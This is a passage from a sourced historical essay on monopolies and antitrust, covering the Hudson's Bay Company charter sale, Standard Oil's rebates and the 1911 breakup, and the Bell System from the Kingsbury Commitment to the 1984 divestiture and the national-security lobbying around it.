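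First Nations had no part in the sale. Since 1763, British law had required an agreement between the Crown and Indigenous nations before settlers could take their land. Canada therefore had to negotiate with First Nations for the territory it had just bought, starting with Treaty 1 in 1871. Ten more treaties followed over the next fifty years. Canada treated the treaties as surrenders of land, while the chiefs who made them said they had agreed to share it.

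The pattern of late intervention that Marcuzzi and Terzi describe fits India, where Parliament took over after a rebellion, better than it fits Rupert's Land. In Rupert's Land the main crisis came after the deal, because the buyer and seller had negotiated it without the inhabitants.

### From landowner to insolvent retailer

After the surrender the Company was an ordinary business with no powers of government. It sold land to settlers, opened department stores and moved its headquarters from London to Canada in the 1970s. In March 2025 it filed for protection from its creditors and began liquidating its stores. At the time it had 80 Hudson's Bay stores and about 9,364 employees, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hudson's Bay Company*. CKPG Today's *A timeline of how Hudson’s Bay has been winding down* reports that a court let the retailer Canadian Tire buy its brands in June, and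 that it took the name of a numbered company in August.

The Company still owned the original charter, because Canada had not asked for it in 1869. The Weston family's holding company offered $12.5 million for the charter in July 2025, and a company owned by David Thomson, the chairman of Thomson Reuters, then offered at least $15 million. The two families later made a joint bid of $18 million. Global News' *$18-million sale of HBC charter to Thomsons, Westons approved by court* (2025) reports that an Ontario judge approved the sale on 11 December.

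The buyers gave the charter to the Archives of Manitoba, the Manitoba Museum, the Canadian Museum of History and the Royal Ontario Museum. CP24's *Public asked to shape future of Hudson's Bay royal charter* (2026) reports that the four institutions announced a public consultation in November 2026 on how to provide access to the charter and teach people about it. The first phase consists of meetings with Indigenous people, online and in five cities, and a national survey will follow. The Manitoba Museum plans to put the charter on display in late 2027.

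## Standard Oil, a private monopoly broken up by the courts

Standard Oil had an ordinary charter from the state of Ohio, which gave it no exclusive rights or powers of government. John D. Rockefeller entered the oil business in Cleveland in 1865 and incorporated the company with his partners in 1870. Its main product was kerosene for lamps. A Standard executive later testified that the company did about 10 per cent of the country's refining in 1870. By 1879 Standard and its allies apparently did 90 to 95 per cent, according to trial evidence collected by McGee (1958) in *Predatory Price Cutting*, though McGee warned that it isn't clear what these figures measure.

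### How Standard Oil took over refining

Oil refineries were cheap to build in the 1860s, and between 100 and 200 firms competed. They tried to agree on prices, but one of them always broke the agreement. Most depended on the railroads to carry their oil to the east coast.

Rockefeller's firm began receiving rebates, or refunds of part of the freight charge, in 1868. Railroads often gave rebates to large shippers, because a railroad has to pay for its track however little traffic it carries. According to Crane (2012), *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, Rockefeller promised the Lake Shore Railroad sixty carloads a day in return, enough to fill whole trains. The railroad's executives claimed that this would cut the round trip between Cleveland and New York from thirty days to ten, and their investment from $900,000 to $300,000. But Rockefeller did not refine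 enough oil to fill sixty cars a day, so he had to make up the difference with oil from other Cleveland refiners.

In some later years the railroads also paid Standard part of the freight its rivals paid on their own oil. Such payments, called drawbacks, were central to the South Improvement Company, a scheme the major railroads worked out in late 1871. One large refiner in each of the four main refining centres would receive a rebate on its own oil and an equal payment on every barrel an independent refiner shipped. In return, these refiners would divide their shipments among the railroads in agreed proportions. Oil producers and independent refiners revolted, and the scheme collapsed in March 1872 before any oil had moved under it.

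By then Rockefeller had used it to buy out his neighbours. Crane reports that he cited the rebates and drawbacks as the reason to sell. The federal government later alleged that by 1872 his group had acquired all but three or four of Cleveland's thirty-five or forty refineries. McGee counted at least seventeen purchases in 1871 and 1872. Standard's lawyers replied that some of the sales began before anyone signed the South Improvement contract in January 1872. This defence is weak because the railroads had settled the contract's terms the previous year and rumours had already spread.

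Standard went on buying for thirty years. The government counted 123 refineries that it bought. The company dismantled at least 75 of them and eventually concentrated its refining in about twenty plants. It also bought 24 pipeline businesses. Whoever owned the pipeline from the wells could decide which refiners got crude oil. C. J. Castle, who sold his small Cleveland refinery to Standard in 1886, implied that he sold partly because he could not get oil from its pipeline.

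### What a secret rebate did to a rival

Crane illustrates the South Improvement terms with a freight rate of $2.00 a barrel, a rebate of 50 cents and an equal payment on rivals' oil. Suppose that Standard and one rival each ship 1,000 barrels:

| | Standard | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Freight at the official rate | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Rebate on its own oil | −$500 | none |
| Payment on the other's oil | −$500 | none |
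| Net cost | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Net cost per barrel | $1.00 | $2.00 |

A rival who could refine oil for 20 cents a barrel less than Standard would still spend 80 cents a barrel more overall. Growing would not help him either, because if he doubled his shipments to 2,000 barrels, Standard would collect another $500 and its own freight would fall to 50 cents a barrel. Secrecy made the disadvantage harder to fight, because a refiner who didn't know what Standard paid could not demand the same terms.

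Werden notes in *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2* that, in one case from the 1880s, a railroad charged a small refiner 35 cents for every 10 cents it charged Standard, and paid Standard the 25-cent difference.

Standard's defenders argue that the rebates were its share of real savings it had created for the railroads. Crane accepts this for part of the rebates, since Standard supplied tank cars and loading facilities and took on the risk of fire. But nobody has shown that the rebates were proportional to the savings, and Standard's lawyers did not argue that they were. They mostly said that everyone got discounts, and a former competitor testified to the same.

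The drawbacks are harder to defend as payment for services. The New York Central paid Standard 18 cents for each barrel of independent oil that Standard handled in its warehouses, which may have been a fair fee. It also paid Standard 10 per cent of the official freight rate. The railroad therefore owed Standard the same amount even if it gave the independent refiner a discount, which discouraged discounts.

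### The dispute over predatory pricing

Standard's critics also accused it of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to ruin a competitor and then raising the price. McGee thought this made little sense. A firm with 75 per cent of a market sells three times as much as all its competitors together, so if their costs are equal it also loses three times as much. The competitors can close for a while and reopen when the price goes up. Buying them out and letting them share in the monopoly's profits is cheaper.

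McGee then tested this reasoning against the record of the federal case, more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. He looked for evidence about every refinery Standard was known to have bought. He found that some owners had done well, including David Reighard, who built three refineries and sold them to Standard. The last two cost Reighard at most $500,000 together, and Standard paid him $50,000 in cash and more than $1.2 million in trust certificates. Among kerosene dealers, McGee found fewer than ten small businesses whose sale or disappearance seemed related to price cutting. He concluded that Standard had gained its monopoly by merger, but called his findings "not a verdict of acquittal".

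McGee's evidence is weaker than the size of the record suggests. Witnesses on both sides had interests to protect, and owners who had received Standard stock had reason to speak well of the company. The Rocky Mountain Oil Company in Colorado, which stopped refining after a price war of about two years, looked most like a victim of predation. McGee explained the war as a manoeuvre by refiners who already supplied Standard and wanted better terms, but his explanation relied heavily on two Standard executives. A firm known for price wars may also be able to buy its rivals more cheaply, so price wars and buyouts are not strict alternatives. Critics have challenged McGee's reading of the record, and *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* (Dalton and Esposito, 2007) re-examined the record because his paper had so much influence on the U.S. Supreme Court's approach to predatory pricing.

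Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, trace the monopoly to the railroads. New refiners could enter the business easily but new railroads could not, so the existing railroads could keep freight rates high by agreement, as long as none secretly cut its price to win traffic. Standard controlled enough oil to enforce such an agreement. If one railroad carried more than its agreed share, Standard moved its shipments to the others. In return, the railroads charged other refiners more, which pushed existing refiners to sell out and kept new ones from starting.

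Granitz and Klein found in the history of the freight agreements that Standard's power over prices vanished whenever the railroad cartel broke down, which suggests that a large share of refining was not enough by itself to control prices. They also point out that Rockefeller worked to stop railroads from offering discounts to independents, which he would not have needed to do if his own rates were low only because his oil was cheaper to carry.

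McGee left railroad rebates out of his study, so both accounts could be right. Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, says preferential rates are now almost universally accepted as crucial to the company's rise in the 1870s. How they worked is less settled. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls the railroad-cartel theory the dominant one but proposes a different explanation. The theory also fits the 1870s better than later decades, when Standard had its own extensive pipelines.

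### The trust of 1882 and the Sherman Act

By the early 1880s Rockefeller's group owned all or part of dozens of companies in several states. In January 1882 the owners put these companies under one management through a trust agreement, which replaced a smaller one from 1879. They transferred the stock of forty companies to nine trustees and received trust certificates, which paid dividends from the profits of the whole group. The trustees voted the stock and could elect themselves as directors of each company. Because the trust was not a corporation, it did not need a state charter. Ohio's lawyers said the state did not learn of the agreements until late 1889.

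Standard's methods were better known. A committee of the New York legislature had publicized its freight rates in 1879. Sugar and whiskey producers copied the trust, and in 1888 both major parties condemned trusts in their election platforms. That year a committee of the House of Representatives heard evidence on Standard and reprinted much of the record of a recent case in which two officers of a company in the trust had been convicted of conspiracy. Prosecutors had accused them of bribing an employee of a competing refinery to cause an explosion there.

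Congress passed the Sherman Act in July 1890. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" between the states or with foreign countries. Section 2 makes it a crime to monopolize, or attempt to monopolize, any part of that trade. The original penalty was a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The Sherman Act did not define monopolizing. When a senator asked whether it would punish a man who won a whole market by superior skill, members of the committee that had written the text said it would not. George Hoar explained that the offence was using means that prevented others from competing fairly, such as buying up everyone else in the business.

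### How Standard escaped Ohio

Ohio acted against Standard Oil before the federal government did. Its attorney general, David Watson, brought a quo warranto action against the charter of Standard Oil of Ohio. According to Ida Tarbell's account, available as The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, the Republican businessman Marcus Hanna and others tried to persuade Watson to drop the case.

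The company argued that it had never joined the trust, because its shareholders had signed the agreement as individuals and a corporation is legally separate from its owners. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Standard Oil Co*, decided on 2 March 1892. The trustees held 34,993 of the company's 35,000 shares, so the trust controlled it as completely as if the company itself had signed. The court held that a corporation's separate identity was a useful fiction, but one that people could not use to hide what the corporation was doing.

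The court declared the agreement void because it aimed at a monopoly. Standard's supporters said the trust had made oil better and cheaper. The judges accepted that this might be true but thought it unwise to rely on the goodwill of a firm that could raise its prices at will. They also thought it would be bad for a republic if a few men became employers and everyone else worked for them.

Even so, Standard of Ohio kept its charter. State law gave Ohio only five years to seek forfeiture, and the court refused to accept the state's ignorance of the trust as an excuse for the delay. The court could still order the company to stop taking part in the trust.

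The trustees then announced that they were dissolving the trust. The federal government later alleged that the dissolution was a sham. The trustees transferred their stock in 64 of the 84 companies they controlled to the other 20, which they and their associates still controlled. In 1897 Ohio began contempt proceedings for disobeying the decree.

In 1899 the group moved its central organization to New Jersey, which allowed a company to own stock in companies from other states. Standard Oil of New Jersey amended its charter, raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its own shares for those of the other companies. It became a holding company, one that controls others by owning their stock, and took over the trustees' former role with New Jersey's permission.

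Ohio could limit what an Ohio corporation did, but it had no authority over a company chartered in New Jersey. Other states could fine or exclude Standard's local subsidiaries, but no state could break up the whole group. According to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, opponents filed thirty-three complaints against the company between 1880 and 1911.

### Tarbell and the federal suit

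Tarbell, a journalist, published a series on Standard in *McClure's Magazine* and expanded it into a two-volume history in 1904. She described the rebates and price wars in detail and helped turn public opinion against the company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers the breakup a mistake, stresses that she was not a neutral observer. Her father had made wooden oil barrels, and she blamed Rockefeller's tank cars for ruining his business. Her brother William, the treasurer of a competitor, Pure Oil, supplied her with information and checked her drafts.

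Her connections are a good reason to check her claims about motives and price wars. They matter less for her claims about the rebates, because New York's investigators had reported on those while she was still unknown.

The federal government sued on 15 November 1906 under the Sherman Act, naming Rockefeller, six other men and about seventy companies and partnerships. An examiner spent nearly two years taking evidence. A federal court ruled for the government in 1909, and Standard appealed.

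### The Supreme Court's decision of 1911

Standard's lawyers argued that a monopoly, in the common law, was an exclusive right granted by the state. Standard had no such grant, so in their view the government had to prove that the company had excluded others by unlawful means. The government replied that the framers of the Constitution had guarded against monopolies granted by the state but had not foreseen ones built by private business, and that Congress passed the Sherman Act to deal with those. Standard's lawyers also argued that the exchange of shares in 1899 had not ended any competition, because the same people had owned all the companies beforehand.

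On 15 May 1911, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States*. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025) notes that the justices unanimously upheld the dissolution. Chief Justice Edward White reasoned that putting so many companies under one owner created a presumption that the owner meant to control the industry and shut others out. He found confirmation in the group's earlier conduct, including its purchases of competitors, its control of transport and its division of the country into districts where its subsidiaries did not compete with each other. He expressly declined to judge each accusation of wrongdoing from the early years, so the Court never settled whether Standard had practised predatory pricing.

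White also reinterpreted the Act. The government wanted the Court to apply the words "every contract" literally. White answered that the Act did not define restraint of trade or list the acts it covered, so judges had to use a standard of reason to decide whether a restraint was undue. This standard, which became known as the rule of reason, gave courts a workable test but made future rulings harder to predict. The government sued U.S. Steel later in 1911, and in 1920 the Supreme Court upheld the giant merger that had created it (Page 2012, *Standard Oil and U.S. Steel*).

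White said that forbidding further violations would not be enough, because the combination was itself the violation. Standard Oil of New Jersey had to distribute its controlling shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders.

### Whether the breakup restored competition

The group split into 34 companies, including the firms that became Exxon and Chevron. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million when the Court ruled to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Theodore Roosevelt joked that Wall Street was praying for "another dissolution", although his own administration had brought the suit.

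The Cato Institute argues that the breakup was unnecessary. Standard's share of refining had fallen from as much as 90 per cent to less than 70 per cent before the decree, as new oil fields opened and competitors such as Texaco and Gulf grew. The dissolution left the same people in control at first, because each shareholder received a proportional stake in every successor. Many of the successors were regional companies that had never competed with one another. The price of gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913.

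Standard's dominance was already declining before 1911, so the courts don't deserve all the credit for ending it. But the Supreme Court found that the 1899 reorganization had increased the company's control over the oil trade. The price rise is weak evidence about competition, since demand for gasoline was growing fast as cars spread. Rockefeller's fortune is also poor evidence that the remedy failed, because the decree was meant to end the combination, and White had said that the Act was meant to protect property, not destroy it. Researchers have tested several explanations for the rise in share values, including higher gasoline prices and an expectation that the breakup would not work, but the data have not confirmed any of them.

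The best evidence on the other side comes from the Cato Institute's own article. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, helped develop thermal cracking, which used high temperatures to more than double the gasoline obtained from a barrel of crude. Headquarters had considered a full-scale plant foolhardy, but Indiana's managers went ahead once their company was independent. The process later spread to the other successors and, under licence, to competitors. One invention is not enough to judge how much competition returned overall, but here the breakup let managers try an idea that the old head office had refused. It also let shareholders sell their stakes in one successor and keep those in another, so common ownership could weaken over time. Some suspicion of collusion remained, and in the 1950s the government sued several of the successors over an alleged international oil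 cartel.

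## The Bell telephone monopoly, regulated for seventy years and then divided

Two years after the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, the federal government let the country's largest telephone company settle an antitrust case. The Bell System kept most of the market for another seventy years while public commissions controlled its prices.

The company's dominance began with Alexander Graham Bell's patents, which started to expire in 1893. Thousands of independent companies then entered the business, many in small towns that Bell had never wired. Between 1894 and 1907, the number of telephones in the country rose from 270,000 to about six million, while Bell's market share fell from 95 per cent to 49 per cent, according to Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*. Competition cut AT&T's return on investment to 8 per cent, from the 46 per cent it had reported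 while the patents lasted.

Competition also divided the network. Hundreds of towns had two telephone systems, and customers of one could not call customers of the other, so a business might need two telephones.

Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, campaigned against rival telephone exchanges under the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". By "universal" he meant that every subscriber should be able to reach every other, not that everyone could afford a telephone. He told shareholders in 1910 that rival exchanges wasted money on duplicate wires and switchboards, and that one regulated company could put the same money into a single network, earn a stable return and attract more capital.

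Vail was right that a telephone is worth more when it reaches more people. That is a reason to connect the networks, but connecting them didn't require a single owner. Governments could instead make rival companies carry each other's calls, as some states had begun to do.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

Vail pursued his plan by buying independent companies, and in 1909 AT&T bought about 30 per cent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. The Justice Department sued in 1913. Its petition, *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, named Vail, his vice president Nathan Kingsbury and a long list of companies, many of them in the Pacific Northwest.

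On 19 December 1913 Kingsbury sent the attorney general a letter, since known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised three things:

- It would sell its stake in Western Union.
- It would stop buying competing telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator, objected.
- It would connect independent companies to its long-distance lines.

In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson told the attorney general that it was "very gratifying" to see the company volunteer to adjust to competition.

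AT&T gave up less with these promises than it seemed to, as *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, explains. Western Union had never been a successful rival in long-distance telephone service. The offer to connect applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and each call carried an extra ten-cent charge. Customers of the independents could call Bell customers but could not receive calls from them. Because the whole call had to travel over Bell's wires, independents had little reason to build a long-distance network.

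The limit on purchases had some effect, but it didn't last. In 1914 the attorney general began to allow mergers between competing local systems, and from 1917 Bell could buy an independent if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. The two sides used such trades to divide up territory, which ended local competition even though the independents survived. In 1921 Congress dropped the limit and let companies merge with the ICC's approval. The ICC approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions put to it by 1934. Figures in History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* show how closely Bell's purchases followed the rules:

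| Period | Rule on purchases | Telephones bought per year | Telephones sold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | None | 136,000 | 43,000 |
| 1913–16 | Lawsuit, then the Commitment | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| 1917–20 | Trades allowed | 84,000 | 50,000 |
| 1921–34 | ICC approval | 80,000 | 11,000 |

By 1939 Bell had 83 per cent of the country's telephones and 98 per cent of its long-distance wire.

### A year of federal control

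During the First World War the government briefly took over the whole telephone system. Congress authorized this in July 1918 to keep the lines running and protect military secrets. But the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had long wanted to make the telephone part of the postal service, and the navy secretary told a House committee that government control "ought to last forever".

Government control of the telephone system lasted from 1 August 1918 to 31 July 1919. Records later published in the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) report *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) show that the government guaranteed the Bell companies' expenses, interest and depreciation, and dividends at their average level for 1915 to 1917. Bell's managers continued to run the system, and Kingsbury told Congress that officials "have not interfered in any sense" with its operation.

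Wages and other costs rose, and under the guarantee the government had to cover any shortfall. On the advice of company officials, Burleson therefore raised long-distance rates in December 1918 and local rates the following March. Several states sued to stop him. AT&T's lawyers prepared much of the government's defence, and the Supreme Court upheld the increases in June 1919.

In February 1919 a letter sent in Vail's name said he wanted federal control of the telephone system extended for a while, partly because state regulators might cancel the new rates once it ended. In May, with the main rate increases in place, he began campaigning to get the system back for AT&T. The war was over, the law allowed control only until peace was formally concluded, and higher bills had made federal control unpopular. Congress returned the system and kept Burleson's rates in force for up to four months.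 Federal control left the government with a deficit of more than $9 million.

AT&T probably didn't plan this result. Kingsbury testified that he had tried to oppose the takeover in 1918, and the FCC's investigators found no record that the company had taken a definite position. They blamed the loss on the compensation contract and saw no evidence of inefficiency by the government, which had hardly run the system at all.

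### How regulators set prices

The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and required interstate telephone charges to be "just and reasonable". State commissions still regulated local service. Both generally let a company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on the money invested in its equipment:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

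The rate base is what the company has invested in its plant, minus the depreciation already charged to customers. In 1914, for example, Bell's local companies earned $43.4 million on a net plant of $655.5 million, a return of 6.6 per cent.

Suppose a local company has a rate base of $100 million and 500,000 customers, and the commission allows it 7 per cent:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating costs | $20 million |
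| Depreciation | $5 million |
| Taxes | $3 million |
| Return (7 per cent of $100 million) | $7 million |
| Allowed revenue | $35 million |
| Average bill per customer | $70 a year |

The formula limits profit, but it gives the company little reason to buy cheaply. This mattered because Bell's local companies bought their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric. Suppose Western charges $10 million for switchboards that are worth $8 million and last twenty years. AT&T makes an extra $2 million at once through Western. The local company then recovers the $2 million from its customers as depreciation, plus about $1.5 million in returns on the undepreciated part.

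To detect overcharging by Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, a regulator needed to know either the market price of the equipment or Western's costs. There was hardly a market, since Western made more than 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment in the 1950s. AT&T argued that Western charged less than other manufacturers, but those manufacturers produced far less and probably had higher costs. State commissions had authority over the local telephone company but not over a manufacturer in another state, and before 1934 they had been unable to get the information they needed about dealings inside the Bell System.

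In 1927 AT&T charged its local companies $38.2 million for the telephones it had been leasing to them, $14.4 million more than their depreciated value in its accounts. A new model soon made those telephones obsolete. In exchange, AT&T cut the fee it charged the local companies from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. But a commission that accepted the sale price would have made customers pay a return on the extra $14.4 million.

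### The consent decree of 1956

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. It dropped this demand after the Defense Department intervened, and the two sides agreed to a consent decree in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free to almost anyone who asked, and later ones for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, so it could not sell computers even though its laboratory had invented the transistor.

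The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studies how other inventors used them by comparing citations to each Bell patent with citations to other firms' patents that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. A new patent has to cite the patents it builds on, so extra citations to Bell's patents suggest extra inventions based on them.

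A working paper of the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), compares 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954, when AT&T offered to license its patents. Over the next five years or so, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

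There was no increase within telecommunications, even though the lawsuit was about that industry. Firms that used Bell's patents to make hearing aids or computers could sell them to anyone, but those that made telephone equipment still had to sell it to Bell's local companies. Because those companies bought from Western, the free patents were of little use to other telephone equipment makers.

Citations are a rough measure, because patent examiners add some of them and because they are a weak guide to an invention's value. AT&T had also begun licensing the transistor in 1952, before the decree, and had taught other firms how to use it. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that both the licences and the teaching helped the technology spread. The earlier programme may therefore explain some of what people credit to the decree,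 though AT&T started that programme while it faced the lawsuit.

### Carterfone and MCI

Bell did not let customers attach equipment from other suppliers to its network. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device called the Carterfone that let people on two-way radios talk to people on the telephone. The user placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to Bell's wires. AT&T told customers they could lose their service for using it. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's rule as unreasonable because the Carterfone did not harm the network. AT&T then made customers rent a protective device from Bell before they could connect other firms' equipment directly. The FCC took until the late 1970s to replace this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

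Competition in long-distance service began in 1969, when the FCC let a small company called MCI build a microwave radio link between Chicago and St Louis and lease private lines on it to businesses. In the mid-1970s MCI started selling ordinary long-distance calls as well. The FCC ordered it to stop, but a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977.

AT&T complained, with some justification, that MCI was taking only the most profitable routes. Regulators had kept long-distance prices above cost and used the surplus to hold down local bills, so a newcomer could undercut AT&T without being more efficient. But MCI also needed AT&T's local Bell companies to connect its calls to customers at both ends, and AT&T had a strong incentive to make that difficult.

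### The lawsuit and the division

The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, accusing Bell of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies and other firms' equipment, and of steering its own purchases to Western Electric. AT&T argued that the FCC's authority over telephones left no room for antitrust law, and the trial did not begin until 1981.

William Baxter, who ran the government's case by then, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration to settle. He thought regulation was part of the problem. A firm that can earn only a limited profit on local calls has a reason to use its local network to win business in markets where regulators watch it less closely. The remedy is therefore to separate the local network from the firm's other businesses.

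AT&T agreed to the breakup in a consent decree announced on 8 January 1982. On 1 January 1984 its local operations became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells". They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks, and they could not make equipment or sell long-distance service outside their local areas. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and could now sell computers.

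The regional companies soon began buying from other suppliers. Western's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*. To measure the breakup's effect on patenting, they compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent relative to the others, or about 1,065 patents a year, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the increase came from firms that already held patents, which suggests that many capable competitors had lacked customers before the breakup.

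Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successors filed 24 per cent fewer patents than expected, but more highly cited ones. I would put less weight on the 24 per cent figure because it comes from comparing Bell with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, in which IBM makes up almost half. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement, which may have changed IBM's behaviour too.

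The overall increase is more convincing, though telecommunications was also going digital in these years and might have outpaced other fields anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise, of about 15 per cent, in oil-related patents after the breakup of Standard Oil. This second result makes a coincidence less likely, and it is broader evidence than the story of one refining process.

### The mergers after 1996

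The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to bring competition to local service as well. It required the regional companies to open their networks to rivals and allowed those that did to sell long-distance service. The regional companies mostly merged instead of competing with one another. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought three of the other six between 1997 and 2006. In 2005 it also bought AT&T, its former parent, and took its name. Two more regional companies merged and became the core of Verizon, which bought MCI in 2006.

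The new AT&T covers much of the old company's territory but does not have its monopoly, so Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) is only partly right to conclude that the old AT&T has "in key respects, reassembled". By 2013 more than a third of American households had given up landlines for mobile phones, and cable companies were selling telephone service too. The new AT&T buys its equipment from other companies, because AT&T spun off Western Electric and Bell Laboratories in 1996.

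### Was the regulated monopoly worth it?

Defenders of the old system point first to universal service. By 1980 more than 90 per cent of American households had a telephone, and the surplus from long-distance calls had helped pay for this. Pai replies that competition had brought telephones to many rural places before Bell regained its dominance. Neither fact shows what competition would have done after 1907, because telephones also became cheaper and more useful. Coverage stayed above 90 per cent after Bell was divided, so by then the country no longer needed a monopoly to keep people connected.

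The better defence of the monopoly is Bell Laboratories. Telephone customers paid for much of its research through their bills, which gave it steady money for work that might not prove useful for decades. It produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and its researchers won nine Nobel Prizes. Watzinger and Schnitzer present evidence that its best work survived the division, but that evidence covers patents filed up to 1990, which is too early to show what happened to research that takes twenty years.

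The same laboratory also supplies some of the best evidence against the monopoly. One of its engineers built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded. AT&T took about seventy years to offer telephones in any colour but black, as Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) note in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*. Competition would have made it harder for AT&T to withhold or delay such products.

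Schnitzer and Watzinger also blame the monopoly for the late arrival of mobile phones, which Finns could buy two years before Americans, but the FCC deserves a good share of the blame. Bell proposed a cellular network in 1971, and the FCC spent more than a decade deciding who could use the radio frequencies. The first American commercial service opened in Chicago in October 1983, a few months before the division took effect.

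## When national security was used to shield monopolies

The Defense Department twice tried to protect AT&T from the Justice Department, successfully in the 1950s and unsuccessfully in 1981. A similar appeal to national security turned a criminal investigation of the world's largest oil companies into a civil lawsuit in 1953. Officials put many of their reasons in letters and memoranda, so we can check how good those reasons were.

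### The suit against Western Electric

In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric. AT&T was then an important defence contractor. It built missiles, managed the Sandia weapons laboratory and would soon work on SAGE, a computerized air-defence network, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric). AT&T persuaded the Defense Department that the breakup would disrupt this work.

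The House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) retells the findings of a House inquiry, published in 1959, into how the case ended. In February 1952, during the Korean War, AT&T's lawyers asked the attorney general to postpone the trial until the war ended, arguing that the trial would take Bell Laboratories staff away from defence work. In March the defense secretary, Robert Lovett, wrote to support the request. He relied on a memo from AT&T's counsel and did not check whether the trial would need the staff who worked on defence. The attorney general refused because he thought a delay would mean "a rather permanent abandonment" of the government's efforts.

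The next attorney general, Herbert Brownell, was more sympathetic. In June 1953 he met AT&T's general counsel, T. Brooke Price, at a resort hotel in West Virginia and told him "that a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Brownell suggested that AT&T look for practices it could give up without really hurting its business. He said he could get the president to approve a settlement in five minutes.

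Soon afterwards the new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to Brownell asking him, "in the interests of national defense", to settle without separating Western Electric. M. J. Kelly, the president of Bell Laboratories, had supplied the text. Kelly had been an unpaid consultant to the Defense Department for the first five months of 1953, while Bell Laboratories paid his salary, and had used the post to lobby against the suit.

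Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, still wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T in November 1954. Price visited the Defense Department's new general counsel, who promptly wrote to Barnes in AT&T's favour. Brownell then gave the negotiations to Edward Foote, a lawyer with little antitrust experience. AT&T sent Foote memoranda on plain paper that claimed to weigh the options objectively but favoured the company. The FCC wrote that regulators could provide "substantial safeguards" against overcharging by Western. Its commissioners had deleted a staff warning that this depended on the regulators' resources. Brownell ordered Foote to settle. The decree of January 1956 left Western in the Bell System, and the two lawyers who had directed the case refused to sign it.

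The House inquiry concluded that AT&T had organized a campaign against the case with help from senior officials at the FCC, the Defense Department and the Justice Department. The House Judiciary Committee was not neutral when it recounted these events in 1992, because it wanted to keep limits on the regional Bell companies and its chairman had served on the committee during the original inquiry. But much of its evidence came from AT&T's files. The Justice Department had refused to hand over its records of the settlement, while the Defense Department gave AT&T copies of the documents it sent to the inquiry.

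Brownell might have settled without the Defense Department's letters, which probably mattered most as support for a decision he already favoured. Barnes had inherited 144 pending antitrust cases and wanted to resolve as many as he could. California's regulators had also found that Western's prices were 45 per cent below the average charged by independent manufacturers.

### The oil cartel case

In October 1951, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff finished a report on agreements among the major international oil companies. The FTC did not publish it because of security objections, but in August 1952 a Senate committee released a version with passages removed. By then President Truman had ordered a grand jury investigation, the step that comes before criminal charges. Prosecutors demanded documents from twenty-one companies, including five large American ones, Royal Dutch Shell, and the Anglo-Iranian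 Oil Company (formerly Anglo-Persian, later BP).

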